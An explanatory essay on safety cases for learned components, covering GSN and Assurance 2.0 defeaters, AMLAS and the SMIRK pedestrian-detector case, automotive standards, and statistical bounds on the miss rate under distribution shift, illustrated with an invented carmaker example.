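Tools that exchange safety cases need a way to store challenges and their effects. The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a shared data model from the standards body Object Management Group, has a flag for counter-arguments and counter-evidence. It also gives each claim exactly one status from a list that includes "asserted", "assumed", "needsSupport" and "defeated". None of the statuses fits a claim that has support but faces an unsettled challenge.

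### How far defeat spreads in GSN

The working group leaves it to experts to judge whether a cross on the strategy also defeats the top goal, and suggests that they record their reasons in the text that accompanies the diagram. In one of its two examples, a challenge defeats the strategy between a goal and its two supporting goals. The experts still consider the goal true, so they leave it uncrossed, but it now has no support, and somebody must fix that before the structure is final. In the other example, counter-evidence defeats one of three goals that support a parent. The experts judge the remaining two to be enough, although the parent and everything that relies on it are now weaker.

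There is good reason not to have a fixed rule, because the arrows don't show how the supporting goals combine. Three supporting goals may be separate reasons to believe the parent goal, so that losing one only weakens its support, or they may be parts of a single reason that fails if any part is lost. The carmaker needs both of its supporting goals, because a low miss rate in the log means little if the log omits misses.

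The disadvantage is that experts disagree. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, cites a study in which Greenwell and colleagues examined three industrial safety cases and found logical fallacies in all of them. The two reviewers of each case differed considerably in the flaws they detected. The sample was small, and the study looked at finding flaws, not tracing their consequences. Still, if reviewers differ over which steps are faulty, two experts could easily put different crosses on the same structure, and GSN has no rule that a third person could use to tell who was right.

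The working group thinks authors are more likely to rebuild a structure after a strong challenge than to trace the challenge's effects through it. Rebuilding is probably fine for a small diagram that its author is still working on, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide about deployment while the challenge is unresolved.

### The values in Assurance 2.0

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives rules for working out which parts of a case an objection affects. The rules label each claim true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported if the case has not established it, either because the author hasn't finished or because an objection stands in the way.

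Assurance 2.0 is stricter than GSN about the steps of an argument. The sub-claims in each step should imply the claim above them outright, and if they don't, the author has to add a side-claim that closes the gap. The carmaker's step from tests to streets would need a side-claim such as "The test evidence represents the whole operating domain." The carmaker left this premise unstated in its GSN diagram, but here it is a node that a reviewer can point to. The chance that the 95% bound is wrong is another gap, which the carmaker could accept as a residual doubt.

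The calculation starts from the leaves, the nodes with nothing beneath them.

| Leaf | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Assumption that the author has marked and justified | True |
| Claim that nobody has supported yet | Unsupported |
| Reference to another safety case | The value of that case's top claim, or unsupported if it has none |
| Objection accepted as a residual doubt, with reasons | False |
| Item of evidence | Makes the claim that describes it true if the evidence is present, and leaves that claim unsupported otherwise |

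Evidence needs a second step because its presence doesn't show that it is good. The lowest claim only describes the evidence, such as "The log records 60,000 encounters and no misses." The claim above it states what the evidence means, for example "The miss rate in the tested conditions is below 1 in 10,000." An assessor judges how strongly the evidence favours this second claim over its opposite, using formulas called confirmation measures. The claim counts as true if the evidence strongly supports it, unsupported if the evidence is weak, and false if the evidence is strongly against it.

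In every other ordinary step, the parent is true if every sub-claim and side-claim is true, and unsupported otherwise. The software treats each step as sound unless somebody objects. Bloomfield and colleagues considered having reviewers tick a box for each step they accept, but preferred objections because reviewers can use them to record why a step is unsound.

### Ordinary and exact defeaters

Bloomfield and colleagues call objections "defeaters" and let them point to any node. A defeater that points to a claim affects that claim, while one that points to a piece of evidence or a reasoning step affects the claim directly above it. They also call ordinary defeaters "exploratory".

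- If the objection is false, the rest of the case stays as it was.
- If the objection is true or unsupported, the affected claim becomes unsupported, whatever else supports it.

In this calculation, the software relies on a person's decision that the objection bears on the node, and does not use the objection's wording. Even a true objection therefore only makes its target unsupported, because it may be an undercutting one, like the objection about wet nights.

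An exact defeater is the precise negation of the claim it points to, so the claim is false if the defeater is true, true if the defeater is false, and unsupported if the defeater is unsupported. Software cannot reliably detect a negation in ordinary English, so the user has to declare that a defeater is exact. The software then ignores any other support for the claim. Authors can use exact defeaters to establish a claim by refuting its negation, a style known as eliminative argumentation.

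The difference matters most when someone replies to an objection. In their introduction, Bloomfield and colleagues write that an objection is refuted if a second, well-supported objection is aimed at it. But under their rules, this works only if the reply is exact. A well-supported ordinary reply makes the objection unsupported, and an unsupported objection still blocks its target. The carmaker therefore has to establish that the objection about wet nights is false, not just that the reviewer argued for it badly. In a Dung framework, any accepted reply would be enough.

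Answering only part of an objection doesn't help either. In the report's main example, an electrician has installed a light, and a reviewer objects that the bulb, the switch or the wiring may work now but fail soon. Any one of these would sustain the objection, so the reviewer lists them as alternatives. Evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED answers only the first. Nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so the objection as a whole stays unsupported, and so does the claim that the light is OK.

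### Why a false sub-claim does not make its parent false

Suppose again that the carmaker's log omits two misses. The sub-claim "The log records every miss" is then false, but the top claim could still be true or false, because the carmaker asserted only that the top claim is true if the sub-claims are true. Marking the top claim false as well would be denying the antecedent, the mistake of inferring "not B" from "if A, then B" and "not A".

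Even with the two misses added, the detector could still be within its limit. "Unsupported" means that the carmaker has lost its reason for saying so. GSN has no third value, so a reader cannot tell from a cross on the top goal alone whether somebody has shown the goal to be false or only removed its support.

As an exception, a false sub-claim does make the parent false if the sub-claims together are equivalent to the parent. The software can't detect this equivalence because it doesn't interpret the wording of claims. Bloomfield and colleagues advise authors to use an exact defeater in such cases.

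### The rain-at-night objection in three states

Suppose the carmaker in the invented case enters the side-claim "The test evidence represents the whole operating domain" as an assumption. With no objections, the side-claim, both sub-claims and the top claim are all true. The reviewer then challenges the side-claim with the objection "No test covers rain at night."

At first this doubt is an unsupported claim, because nobody has checked the test records yet. It is still enough to make the side-claim unsupported, even though the carmaker declared it an assumption, and the top claim becomes unsupported too.

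The reviewer then finds the test schedule, which lists the weather and time of every encounter and has no entry for rain after dark. The objection is now true, or *sustained*. The side-claim and the top claim are still unsupported, so a manager who looks only at the top claim cannot tell an unconfirmed worry from a documented gap. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and tell the reader to check the value of the objection itself. If it is unsupported, somebody needs to finish investigating it. If it is true, the carmaker has to change the argument and perhaps the system. It could run the missing tests, remove rainy nights from the operating domain, or add a monitor that stops the car from driving itself in those conditions.

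Suppose the carmaker obtains the supplier's trial report, adds it to the test evidence and attaches the exact defeater "Some tests cover rain at night" to the objection. If an assessor accepts the report, the exact defeater is true and the objection is false, or *refuted*. The side-claim returns to its earlier value, and the top claim is true again.

| State of the objection | Value of the objection | Value of the side-claim | Value of the top claim |
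| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare doubt | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Sustained | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Refuted | False | True | True |

The objection is rather easy to refute, though, because the reviewer worded it so that a single encounter on a wet night would have made it false. A better wording would have been "The tests do not show that the detector stays within its limit in rain at night", since refuting that takes about 30,000 wet-night encounters without a miss. The rules cannot be used to detect a badly worded objection, because they do not depend on what objections mean.

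The refutation is also easy to reverse. If the reviewer presents the photographs of floodlights to argue that the track was not dark, the exact defeater becomes unsupported, and so do the objection, the side-claim and the top claim.

### Translation into answer set programming

Bloomfield and colleagues translate these rules into answer set programming, a form of logic programming. A program is a list of rules, each with a head and a body separated by the symbol `:-`. The head holds if everything in the body holds. The carmaker's main step becomes:

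```
top_claim :- low_rate_in_tests, log_complete, tests_representative.
```

The language has two kinds of negation. `-p` holds if the program can prove that p is false, while `not p` holds if the program cannot prove p. If the program can prove neither p nor its negation, `not p` holds but `-p` does not, and the claim takes the third value, unsupported.

An ordinary objection adds a term with a minus sign to the rule for the claim it affects. The side-claim was an assumption, so its rule now contains nothing else:

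```
tests_representative :- -no_wet_night_tests.
```

The side-claim holds only if the program can prove the objection false. If it proves the objection true, or proves nothing, the body fails and the side-claim stays unproved. An exact defeater needs two rules, one for each direction:

```
no_wet_night_tests :- -wet_nights_tested.
-no_wet_night_tests :- wet_nights_tested.
```

The programmer's choice of negation in the side-claim's rule determines whether the carmaker or the reviewer has to do the proving. If the rule used `not` instead of the minus sign, a bare doubt would have no effect, because the program could not prove the doubt and `not no_wet_night_tests` would hold. The side-claim would then stand until somebody proved the objection.

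*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes software that performs the translation. The software is part of Clarissa, a set of tools funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, and works inside a safety-case editor called ASCE. It exports a case to s(CASP), a solver that works backwards from a question and shows how it reached its answer. The user first asks whether the top claim follows. If it doesn't, the user can query its negation, and the solver returns the unresolved objections.

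The tool did not implement all of the rules when Bloomfield and colleagues published them. They note that it did not support "refutational reasoning", the ability to assess a claim as false as well as true or unsupported. The rules for counter-evidence, refuted objections and exact defeaters all require that ability. Users could mark an objection as "addressed", and the software then treated it as a comment. The carmaker would presumably have had to retire the objection about wet nights this way.

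The solver can also look for gaps that no reviewer has raised. Murugesan and colleagues tried this on a safety case for ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for drones. They used a rule to search for any assessment that the case did not show to be complete, and the solver found the security assessment. The carmaker could list every combination of light and weather in its operating domain and search for any without tests, which would identify rain at night. The method would find the child in a carnival costume only if somebody had put carnival costumes on the list. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases in aviation and nuclear power, but they do not say how many flaws the analysis found.

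### What a bare doubt does under each method

The methods differ most in how they treat an objection made without evidence or argument, such as "I'm not sure the tests cover rain at night."

| Method | How the doubt enters | Effect on the claim it targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dung's frameworks, with grounded acceptance | As an argument, if the reviewer chooses to count it as one | The claim is "out" until somebody answers the doubt |
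| ASPIC+ | Only once the reviewer has built an argument for it from premises and rules | None before then; afterwards, it depends on the type of attack and sometimes on relative strength |
| GSN | As a goal with nothing beneath it and a dashed arrow | "In doubt" by the definitions, "defeated" in the worked example |
| Assurance 2.0 | As a defeater with nothing beneath it | Unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it |

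In Dung's frameworks, an unsupported doubt and a hundred-page report have the same effect if both appear as unattacked arguments. ASPIC+ requires an objector to assert something as an argument, but stating the doubt as an ordinary premise is enough. In GSN, the diagram is a record for experts, who can decide for themselves how seriously to take a doubt.

Assurance 2.0 produces much the same result as Dung's frameworks, for a different reason. Under grounded acceptance, the safety argument fails because the doubt is accepted. In Assurance 2.0, it fails because the case's author has to rule out the doubt and has not done so, even though nobody has accepted it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which applies the same rules to an AI system that might help hackers, states that the claim stays unsupported if the investigators can neither sustain nor refute the objection.

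Bloomfield and Rushby did not base their method on a defeasible logic, which draws provisional conclusions from conflicting information. In the standard example, we conclude that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Defeasible logics have rules for deciding which of the conflicting statements should prevail. Rushby argued in 2013 that this is neither necessary nor desirable when evaluating a safety case. People who disagree about whether Tweety can fly should settle the question, correct the premises and then reason in ordinary logic. The 2024 report adds that objections in a safety case are temporary. A finished case has no active objections, so the rules only have to show which parts people are contesting, not which side should prevail.

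This reasoning is persuasive for the invented example in which the clean tests conflict with the road trial. An assessor using a defeasible logic that ranked the tests higher would accept the safety argument without anyone finding out why the detector missed three pedestrians. The reasoning is weaker when a decision is due and the experts still disagree. Assurance 2.0 then allows only the verdict "unsupported", whether the doubt is trivial or grave.

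The rule on bare doubts also lets anyone stall a safety case with a single sentence. One remedy is to require more from the objector. Gohar and colleagues propose that every objection should have a card covering who, what, when, where, why and how, and they list 16 things to document. The card for the wet-night objection would include the reviewer's expertise, the version of the detector, the premises behind the objection, the conditions in which it applies and how severe the consequences could be. It would also include the replies, even rejected ones, and any event that should reopen the matter. Gohar and colleagues expect that requiring a clear rationale will discourage frivolous challenges. That seems plausible, but they have tried the cards on only two example systems and have not yet run user studies. The paperwork could also discourage a junior engineer with a vague but justified worry.

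The other remedy is to accept the doubt as residual, which sets the objection to "false" and restores the claim. The calculation then treats an accepted doubt the same as a refuted one. Only the written justification distinguishes them, and it has to show that the risk is tolerable in both likelihood and impact. Under these rules, the open hazard H73 would have kept the top claim of the Nimrod safety case unsupported. But if the project team had entered its later "tolerable" rating as an accepted doubt, the top claim could have become true again unless a reviewer read the justification and objected.

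## How a safety case for a learned component is built and where objections attach

A reviewer can check much of the safety argument for ordinary software by reading. Engineers split each safety requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to particular lines of code. The reviewer can then trace the requirement "brake if the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance" to the lines that calculate the distance, and trace any line back to the reason for it.

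This trail stops at the edge of a learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian detector with about 7.5 million learned parameters, which no reviewer could match to individual requirements.

The requirements are also hard to write. Drivers know what a pedestrian is without a definition, but engineers have to put that knowledge into words or examples for a machine. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify a "semantic gap". Developers often leave the requirement implicit in the training data, so that a pedestrian is whatever the labelled examples have in common. That works for everyday cases, but dangerous situations are rare, and the data may contain few or no examples of them.

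AMLAS, a method from the University of York, replaces code tracing with a chain of measurable requirements. In one of its examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify the pedestrians there. The engineers turn this into requirements on the detector's outputs, such as finding people with at least 93% accuracy, whatever their pose. They then derive requirements on the data from these output requirements. An independent team then tests the model on data its developers have never seen.

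A failed test is harder to act on for a learned component than for ordinary software. An engineer who finds a mistake in a braking rule can correct it, but developers rarely know what to change inside a learned model, so they often collect more data.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS mainly covers components trained on labelled examples before use. It takes the acceptable level of risk from regulators or from the safety analysis of the whole system. It specifies claims and evidence for each of its six stages. The last column of the table below adds the objection that best fits each stage.

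| Stage | Claim | Main evidence | Natural objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment | Descriptions of the system, the component and the environment | Undermining: the hazard analysis allocated the wrong requirements |
| Safety requirements | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the system's safety requirements | Expert review, simulation | Undercutting: a component could meet them and still be dangerous |
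| Data | The data are sufficient for training and testing | Justified data requirements, a log of how the team made the data, validation results | Undercutting if conditions are missing, undermining if labels are wrong |
| Model learning | The developers built the model appropriately, and it passes internal tests | Internal test results, a development log | Undercutting: the developers fitted the model to the tests |
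| Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that are new to it | Independent tests, mathematical proofs | Undercutting: the tests or proofs do not represent real use |
| Deployment | The requirements still hold once the model is part of a working system | Integration tests, a log of expected errors, monitoring | Undercutting: the simulator leaves out real difficulties |

The scoping claim rests on an explicit assumption that the safety analysis of the whole system defined the component's requirements correctly. The evidence for this belongs in the safety case for the whole system, so a reviewer who has only the component's case cannot check the assumption. The description of the environment can also go out of date. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict which intensive-care patients with COVID-19 will die. The models' predictions are highly sensitive to which patients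 a hospital admits to intensive care, and this changes with demand and capacity.

The difficulty at the requirements stage is that engineers can measure a model's accuracy but not its safety. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than misreading it as 70 mph, yet an overall accuracy figure counts each as one error. The limit in the invented pedestrian example has the same weakness because it counts all missed pedestrians equally. A detector could stay within the limit even if every miss happened at 50 km/h, when a collision is most likely to kill.

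During model learning, developers train many candidate models and choose among them using the internal tests. The chosen model's score is partly luck, just as the best of 50 coin-tossers will have thrown more heads than average. AMLAS therefore requires separate verification data, hidden from the developers.

The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, such as a foggy, icy road with another vehicle on the wrong side. This works well for finding faults, but the data is a poor basis for estimating how often they will occur, because hard cases are more common in it than on the road. To bound the miss rate, the invented carmaker would still need randomly drawn encounters.

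Mathematical proofs have a different limitation. Engineers can sometimes prove that a model's answer for one image will stay the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user can learn little from this about how the model performs in rain.

In deployment, the system around the model can compensate for some of its errors. AMLAS gives the example of a car that decides whether a pedestrian is present by majority vote over several consecutive camera images. If the detector is right in 80% of images and its errors are independent, a vote over five images is right about 94% of the time. But consecutive images show almost the same scene, so whatever causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the next, and the gain may be much smaller.

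### Relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy

AMLAS judges data by four criteria, and data can fail each of them separately.

Data are relevant if they resemble what the component will meet in use. Aerial photographs of roads are not relevant for a car's camera, and X-rays from machines found only outside Britain are not relevant for a tool that British hospitals will use. In the invented case, data from the supplier's night-time trial are not relevant if floodlights lit the track.

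Data are complete when they cover the conditions that matter, including their combinations. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a system that must recognise 43 types of road sign at 7 times of day, in 7 kinds of weather and with 8 degrees of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Each further condition multiplies the total, so ten kinds of street lighting would raise it to 168,560. Hawkins and colleagues accept that the data for most practical systems will have gaps, and ask developers to explain why the remaining gaps are not a problem.

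Balanced data contain enough examples of each relevant group or condition. DeepMind reported excellent results for a model that detects acute kidney failure, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male, so the model could do much worse for women. A test set with the same imbalance would hide such a gap, because the women's results would barely affect the average.

Accurate data have correct labels, but even experts can find it difficult to label data correctly. In a study of retinal images that Hawkins and colleagues cite, three specialists labelled the images first by majority vote and then by adjudicating their disagreements. The same model had 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels than with the majority-vote labels. Labelling errors can also make a model look better than it is, as when the invented test team logged two missed pedestrians as detected.

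An objection to accuracy therefore undermines the evidence, while objections to relevance, completeness and balance undercut the argument built on it.

### SMIRK, a safety case for a pedestrian detector

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a system that brakes a car when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They believe they were the first to apply the full method without having helped create it. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Its detector is several years old, so its scores don't show what current detectors can do. The case is useful because the code, data and argument are all public, so anyone can look for objections.

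Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the operating domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The requirements cover only upright people, so they exclude a person lying in the road.

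A radar detects objects and alerts the rest of the system when a collision is less than four seconds away. The pedestrian detector then examines the camera image. If it reports a pedestrian, an out-of-distribution check tests whether the object resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

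The hazard analysis identified two dangers: failing to detect a pedestrian and braking when nothing is there. Both can be fatal. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can usually brake instead, but the driver has no chance to counteract sudden braking for no reason.

The numerical requirements come largely from earlier research, and the 93% accuracy target comes from a worked example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues checked that target in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests, but they did not derive it from an acceptable collision rate. A reviewer could therefore object at the requirements stage that the vehicle might still hit too many people even if its detector meets the target.

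Borg and colleagues scripted 616 scenes for each of the eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue. They used three figures for development and two for internal tests. The other three, a businesswoman, a boy and a male road worker, appeared only in the verification data, which engineers from a separate company used for independent tests. The table gives the results on those data, with and without the out-of-distribution check.

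| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the written requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

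Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK, with the check, met every requirement, but the last row casts doubt on this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image runs, while the test report applies a limit of 3%. The result was 2.3%, which meets only the looser limit. By the written requirements, neither version passes everything, because the detector alone makes too many false detections and the detector with the check misses too many pedestrians in quick succession. One of the two limits may be a misprint, but until somebody establishes which is correct, the claim that SMIRK meets its requirements is rebutted.

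To test the whole system, the test team ran 25 scenes with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two, which began with the person only 15 or 20 metres away. It never braked in 13 other scenes, which used cones, cubes and other simple shapes.

### The out-of-distribution check in SMIRK

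The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs images like those in its training data well and others less well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object. On the verification data, the check rejected every simple shape that the detector had mistaken for a person.

The check also rejected many people, adding 2,762 images in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 showed the road worker, presumably because his clothes were unlike those of the three figures in the training data. With the check, SMIRK missed him in about 3.8% of images, compared with 0.1% for the businesswoman. Borg and colleagues discuss distant children as a weak point but do not comment on this difference, which counts against their requirement that SMIRK recognise pedestrians whatever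 their appearance.

Once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it keeps treating that object as one, so wrongly rejecting a pedestrian in a single image would leave the driver to brake. However, the road worker appeared in four of the 25 system tests, and the car braked for him each time.

The check does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because it runs only after the detector has reported one. It is also switched off within 10 metres, where it proved unreliable. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole camera image. That version showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but failed to tell simple shapes from people. The final version receives only the area around the detected object, so it is probably less able to detect that the car has left its operating domain. A carmaker that answered the objection about rainy nights by adding a check of this kind would have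 to show that the check responds to rain and darkness and that the car then does something safe.

### Why most objections to learned components undercut

Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their simulated scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds, the only objects that could be mistaken for people are simple shapes, and every pedestrian has the same radar signature. Nobody has systematically analysed how the safety case would transfer to a real vehicle. A reviewer could add that the 208,884 verification images come from only 1,888 scripted scenes. Images from one scene are much alike, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent encounters would.

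None of these objections gives a reason to think that SMIRK fails in its operating domain. This is typical, because a safety claim extends beyond the sample that was tested. A critic can undercut the claim just by giving a good reason to think that the sample differs from real use, and may find that reason in the developer's own documents. Rebutting the claim requires evidence of failures, which the critic usually has to run the system to find.

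Hawkins distinguishes risk arguments, which concern the causes of hazards, from confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust the risk argument. In AMLAS, the arguments about data and model learning are confidence arguments, attached to the claim that the model meets its requirements. A successful objection to these arguments reduces trust in that claim but does not contradict it. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, require a separate justification for each step from evidence to claim, which gives an undercutting objection an explicit target.

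Test failures are the main exception. The five-image result rebuts the claim that SMIRK meets its written requirements, and the road worker's results count against the claim about appearance. But a system that misses a requirement can still be safe if the requirement is stricter than necessary or the driver compensates.

Undercutting objections can still take a lot of work to answer. Suppose the invented carmaker retrains its detector with added images of rainy nights. The result is a different detector, and the 60,000 clean encounters are evidence about the old one. Unless the carmaker can show that retraining left performance elsewhere unchanged, it has to repeat those tests as well as run the missing ones. AMLAS accordingly requires developers to go through the deployment stage again for every update. Testing the existing detector on rainy nights first is less work, since it might pass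 and not need retraining.

### What the automotive and autonomy standards ask for

ISO 26262, the long-established standard for safety-related electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. A learned detector can miss a pedestrian when nothing has malfunctioned, and ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this kind of hazard. In the draft of ISO 21448 that Borg and colleagues followed, engineers test the system against known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the system is to meet any that remain. If the remaining risk is too high, they must change the system. In the invented case, rain at night is a known scenario, and the search for unknown ones would have to cover the odd situations.

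ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI in production cars. It has chapters on data, testing and the assurance argument, including how to evaluate the argument and how to combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. It also covers re-evaluating the argument periodically while the cars are in use, and repeating validation and approval after retraining. ISO appears to have abandoned a proposed second part on general requirements, which it listed under status code 00.98 in March 2026.

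ISO/PAS 8800 sets out principles for building a safety argument specific to each project, rather than detailed requirements for what makes a learned component safe enough. ISO explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology is changing too quickly, for detailed requirements to be possible. Bloomfield and colleagues say that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, similarly sets high-level objectives and expects a structured safety case, but avoids stating exactly how to show that the objectives are met. A manufacturer therefore has to propose its own targets and evidence, and a reviewer who objects that the tests omit rainy nights has to judge the manufacturer's answer on its merits.

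## The objection that deployment differs from the tests

A reviewer judging an answer to the objection about rainy nights needs to know how much those nights could raise the detector's miss rate. Let P be the mixture of encounters in the invented carmaker's tests, and Q the mixture the car will meet in use. The 60,000 test encounters without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the average miss rate under P is below 0.00005. The carmaker's top goal concerns the average under Q, and the objection undercuts the step from the average under P to the average under Q.

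### Kinds of shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by what changes. For the detector, the input is a camera image and the right answer is whether the image shows a pedestrian.

| Kind of shift | What changes | In the invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of input occurs, but not the right answer for a given input | Rainy nights occur in use but not in the tests |
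| Label shift | How often each answer is right, but not what the inputs look like for a given answer | The car moves to a district with far more pedestrians |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | The carmaker decides that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians |
| Shift caused by the deployment | Any of these, because the system is in use | People learn that the car always stops, and step out in front of it |

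Rain at night is mainly covariate shift, because it changes how a person looks but the correct label is still "person". The label shift in the table would not change the miss rate per encounter, because every encounter involves a pedestrian. But the car would have more encounters per kilometre, and so more misses per kilometre, which a limit stated per encounter does not capture.

Concept shift can be hard to notice because the inputs may look familiar. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models to estimate carbon monoxide from the readings of a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian street. They used readings from before December 2004 for training and tested the models on readings from that winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier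 range. But the cold and the sensor's ageing had changed how the readings related to carbon monoxide levels. Error margins designed to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it only 71% to 92% of the time, depending on the method.

When the deployment itself causes the shift, the carmaker cannot sample Q before release, because Q does not exist yet. This is one reason to release a system in stages.

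### Two bounds on the miss rate in use

Let r(x) be the chance that the detector misses in an encounter of kind x. The average miss rates in the tests and in use are

R(P) = Σ P(x) r(x) and R(Q) = Σ Q(x) r(x).

Both formulas use the same r(x), so what follows does not cover concept shift or an ageing camera.

Suppose that no kind of encounter is more than B times as common in use as in the tests, so that Q(x) ≤ B × P(x) for every x. Then

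R(Q) = Σ Q(x) r(x) ≤ Σ B × P(x) r(x) = B × R(P).

This is the density-ratio bound. With B = 2, the carmaker's 0.00005 becomes 0.0001, which just meets its limit. If dry nights made up 10% of the tests, for example, they could then make up at most 20% of use. With B = 3, the figure becomes 0.00015, which exceeds the limit.

Bishop and Povyakalo obtained the same factor for nuclear protection systems in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016). Engineers of these systems also have to guess how often each kind of emergency will occur. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret the factor as a reduction in the number of relevant tests. At B = 3, the carmaker's 60,000 encounters count as only 20,000, which gives a bound of 3/20,000, or 0.00015.

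For rain at night the density-ratio bound gives nothing, because P contains no such encounters and no finite B is large enough. The carmaker could instead start from the difference between the two averages:

R(Q) − R(P) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) r(x).

No r(x) is below 0 or above 1. The sum is therefore at most what remains after setting r(x) to 1 wherever Q(x) is larger than P(x), and to 0 everywhere else. Statisticians call that amount the total variation distance between P and Q. It is also the largest difference between the shares that P and Q give to any set of encounters. So

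R(Q) ≤ R(P) + total variation distance.

The carmaker's margin is 0.00005, so the distance between test and deployment conditions can be no more than about that. If rainy nights make up 0.5% of use and none of the tests, the distance is at least 0.005, which is at least 100 times the limit. The bound is this strict because it allows for a detector that misses every pedestrian in the conditions missing from the tests.

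Even if P and Q were this close, the carmaker could hardly show it. Measuring a share of 0.5% to within 0.00005, with 95% confidence, would take about 7.6 million recorded encounters, and rain at night is only one condition. Hore and Barber (2026) proved a stronger result for continuous measurements in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*. Any method that guarantees a 95% upper bound on the distance, without assumptions about P and Q, must return the useless bound of 1 at least 95% of the time. This holds for samples of any size, even if P and Q are identical. Two samples of continuous measurements almost never share a value, so the data cannot rule out that P and Q do not overlap at all. The distance can be bounded if both distributions are first blurred slightly, as Hore and Barber propose, but a detector may be sensitive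 to details that the blurring removes.

Sorting encounters into categories makes the problem more manageable. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) splits weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed into two levels each, which gives 32 categories. It treats the share of each category in real use as unknown, starts from a range of prior assumptions about these shares, updates them on the observed counts, and reports the distance between tests and use as an interval. This assumes that tests and use are alike within each category. Merging categories can hide differences between tests and use, but it can't create them. For example, one of the paper's two weather levels is "adverse", so tests in drizzle could appear to match use in blizzards.

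### Testing rainy nights separately

The carmaker does not have to show that P and Q are alike. It can test the missing condition and give the result the weight that the condition has in use. Suppose that rainy nights make up 0.5% of encounters in use, and that the old tests represent the other 99.5%. Then

R(Q) = 0.995 × R(other conditions) + 0.005 × R(rainy nights).

The old tests bound R(other conditions) at 0.00005. If the carmaker now runs 300 encounters on rainy nights without a miss, they bound R(rainy nights) at about 3/300, or 0.01. The sum is

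0.995 × 0.00005 + 0.005 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or 0.0000994 with unrounded figures, just inside the limit. A single miss among the 300 would raise it to about 0.00013.

The 300 tests are enough because the limit applies to an average. Showing that the detector meets the same limit on rainy nights alone would take about 30,000 clean encounters. The 300 show only that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 there, and people who walk home in the rain might not accept a risk a hundred times the limit just because the average meets it. The phrase "within its operating domain" in the top goal could mean on average or in every condition, and the carmaker should decide which before it plans the tests.

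The sum of the two bounds also has a lower confidence level, 90% rather than 95%. Each bound comes from a procedure that fails at most 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%. Using 97.5% bounds would restore the carmaker's 95% confidence in the sum, but would take about 475 rainy-night encounters.

Bishop and Povyakalo have a more economical method. Adding the two bounds allows for a detector whose two miss rates are both at their upper limits, but such a detector would have had only a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of a clean record in both sets of tests. They therefore consider every pair of miss rates under which the whole record had at least a 5% chance of being clean, and look for the pair with the worst average. To a close approximation, which errs on the safe side, the answer is

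bound = 3 × the largest value of (share of use ÷ number of clean tests).

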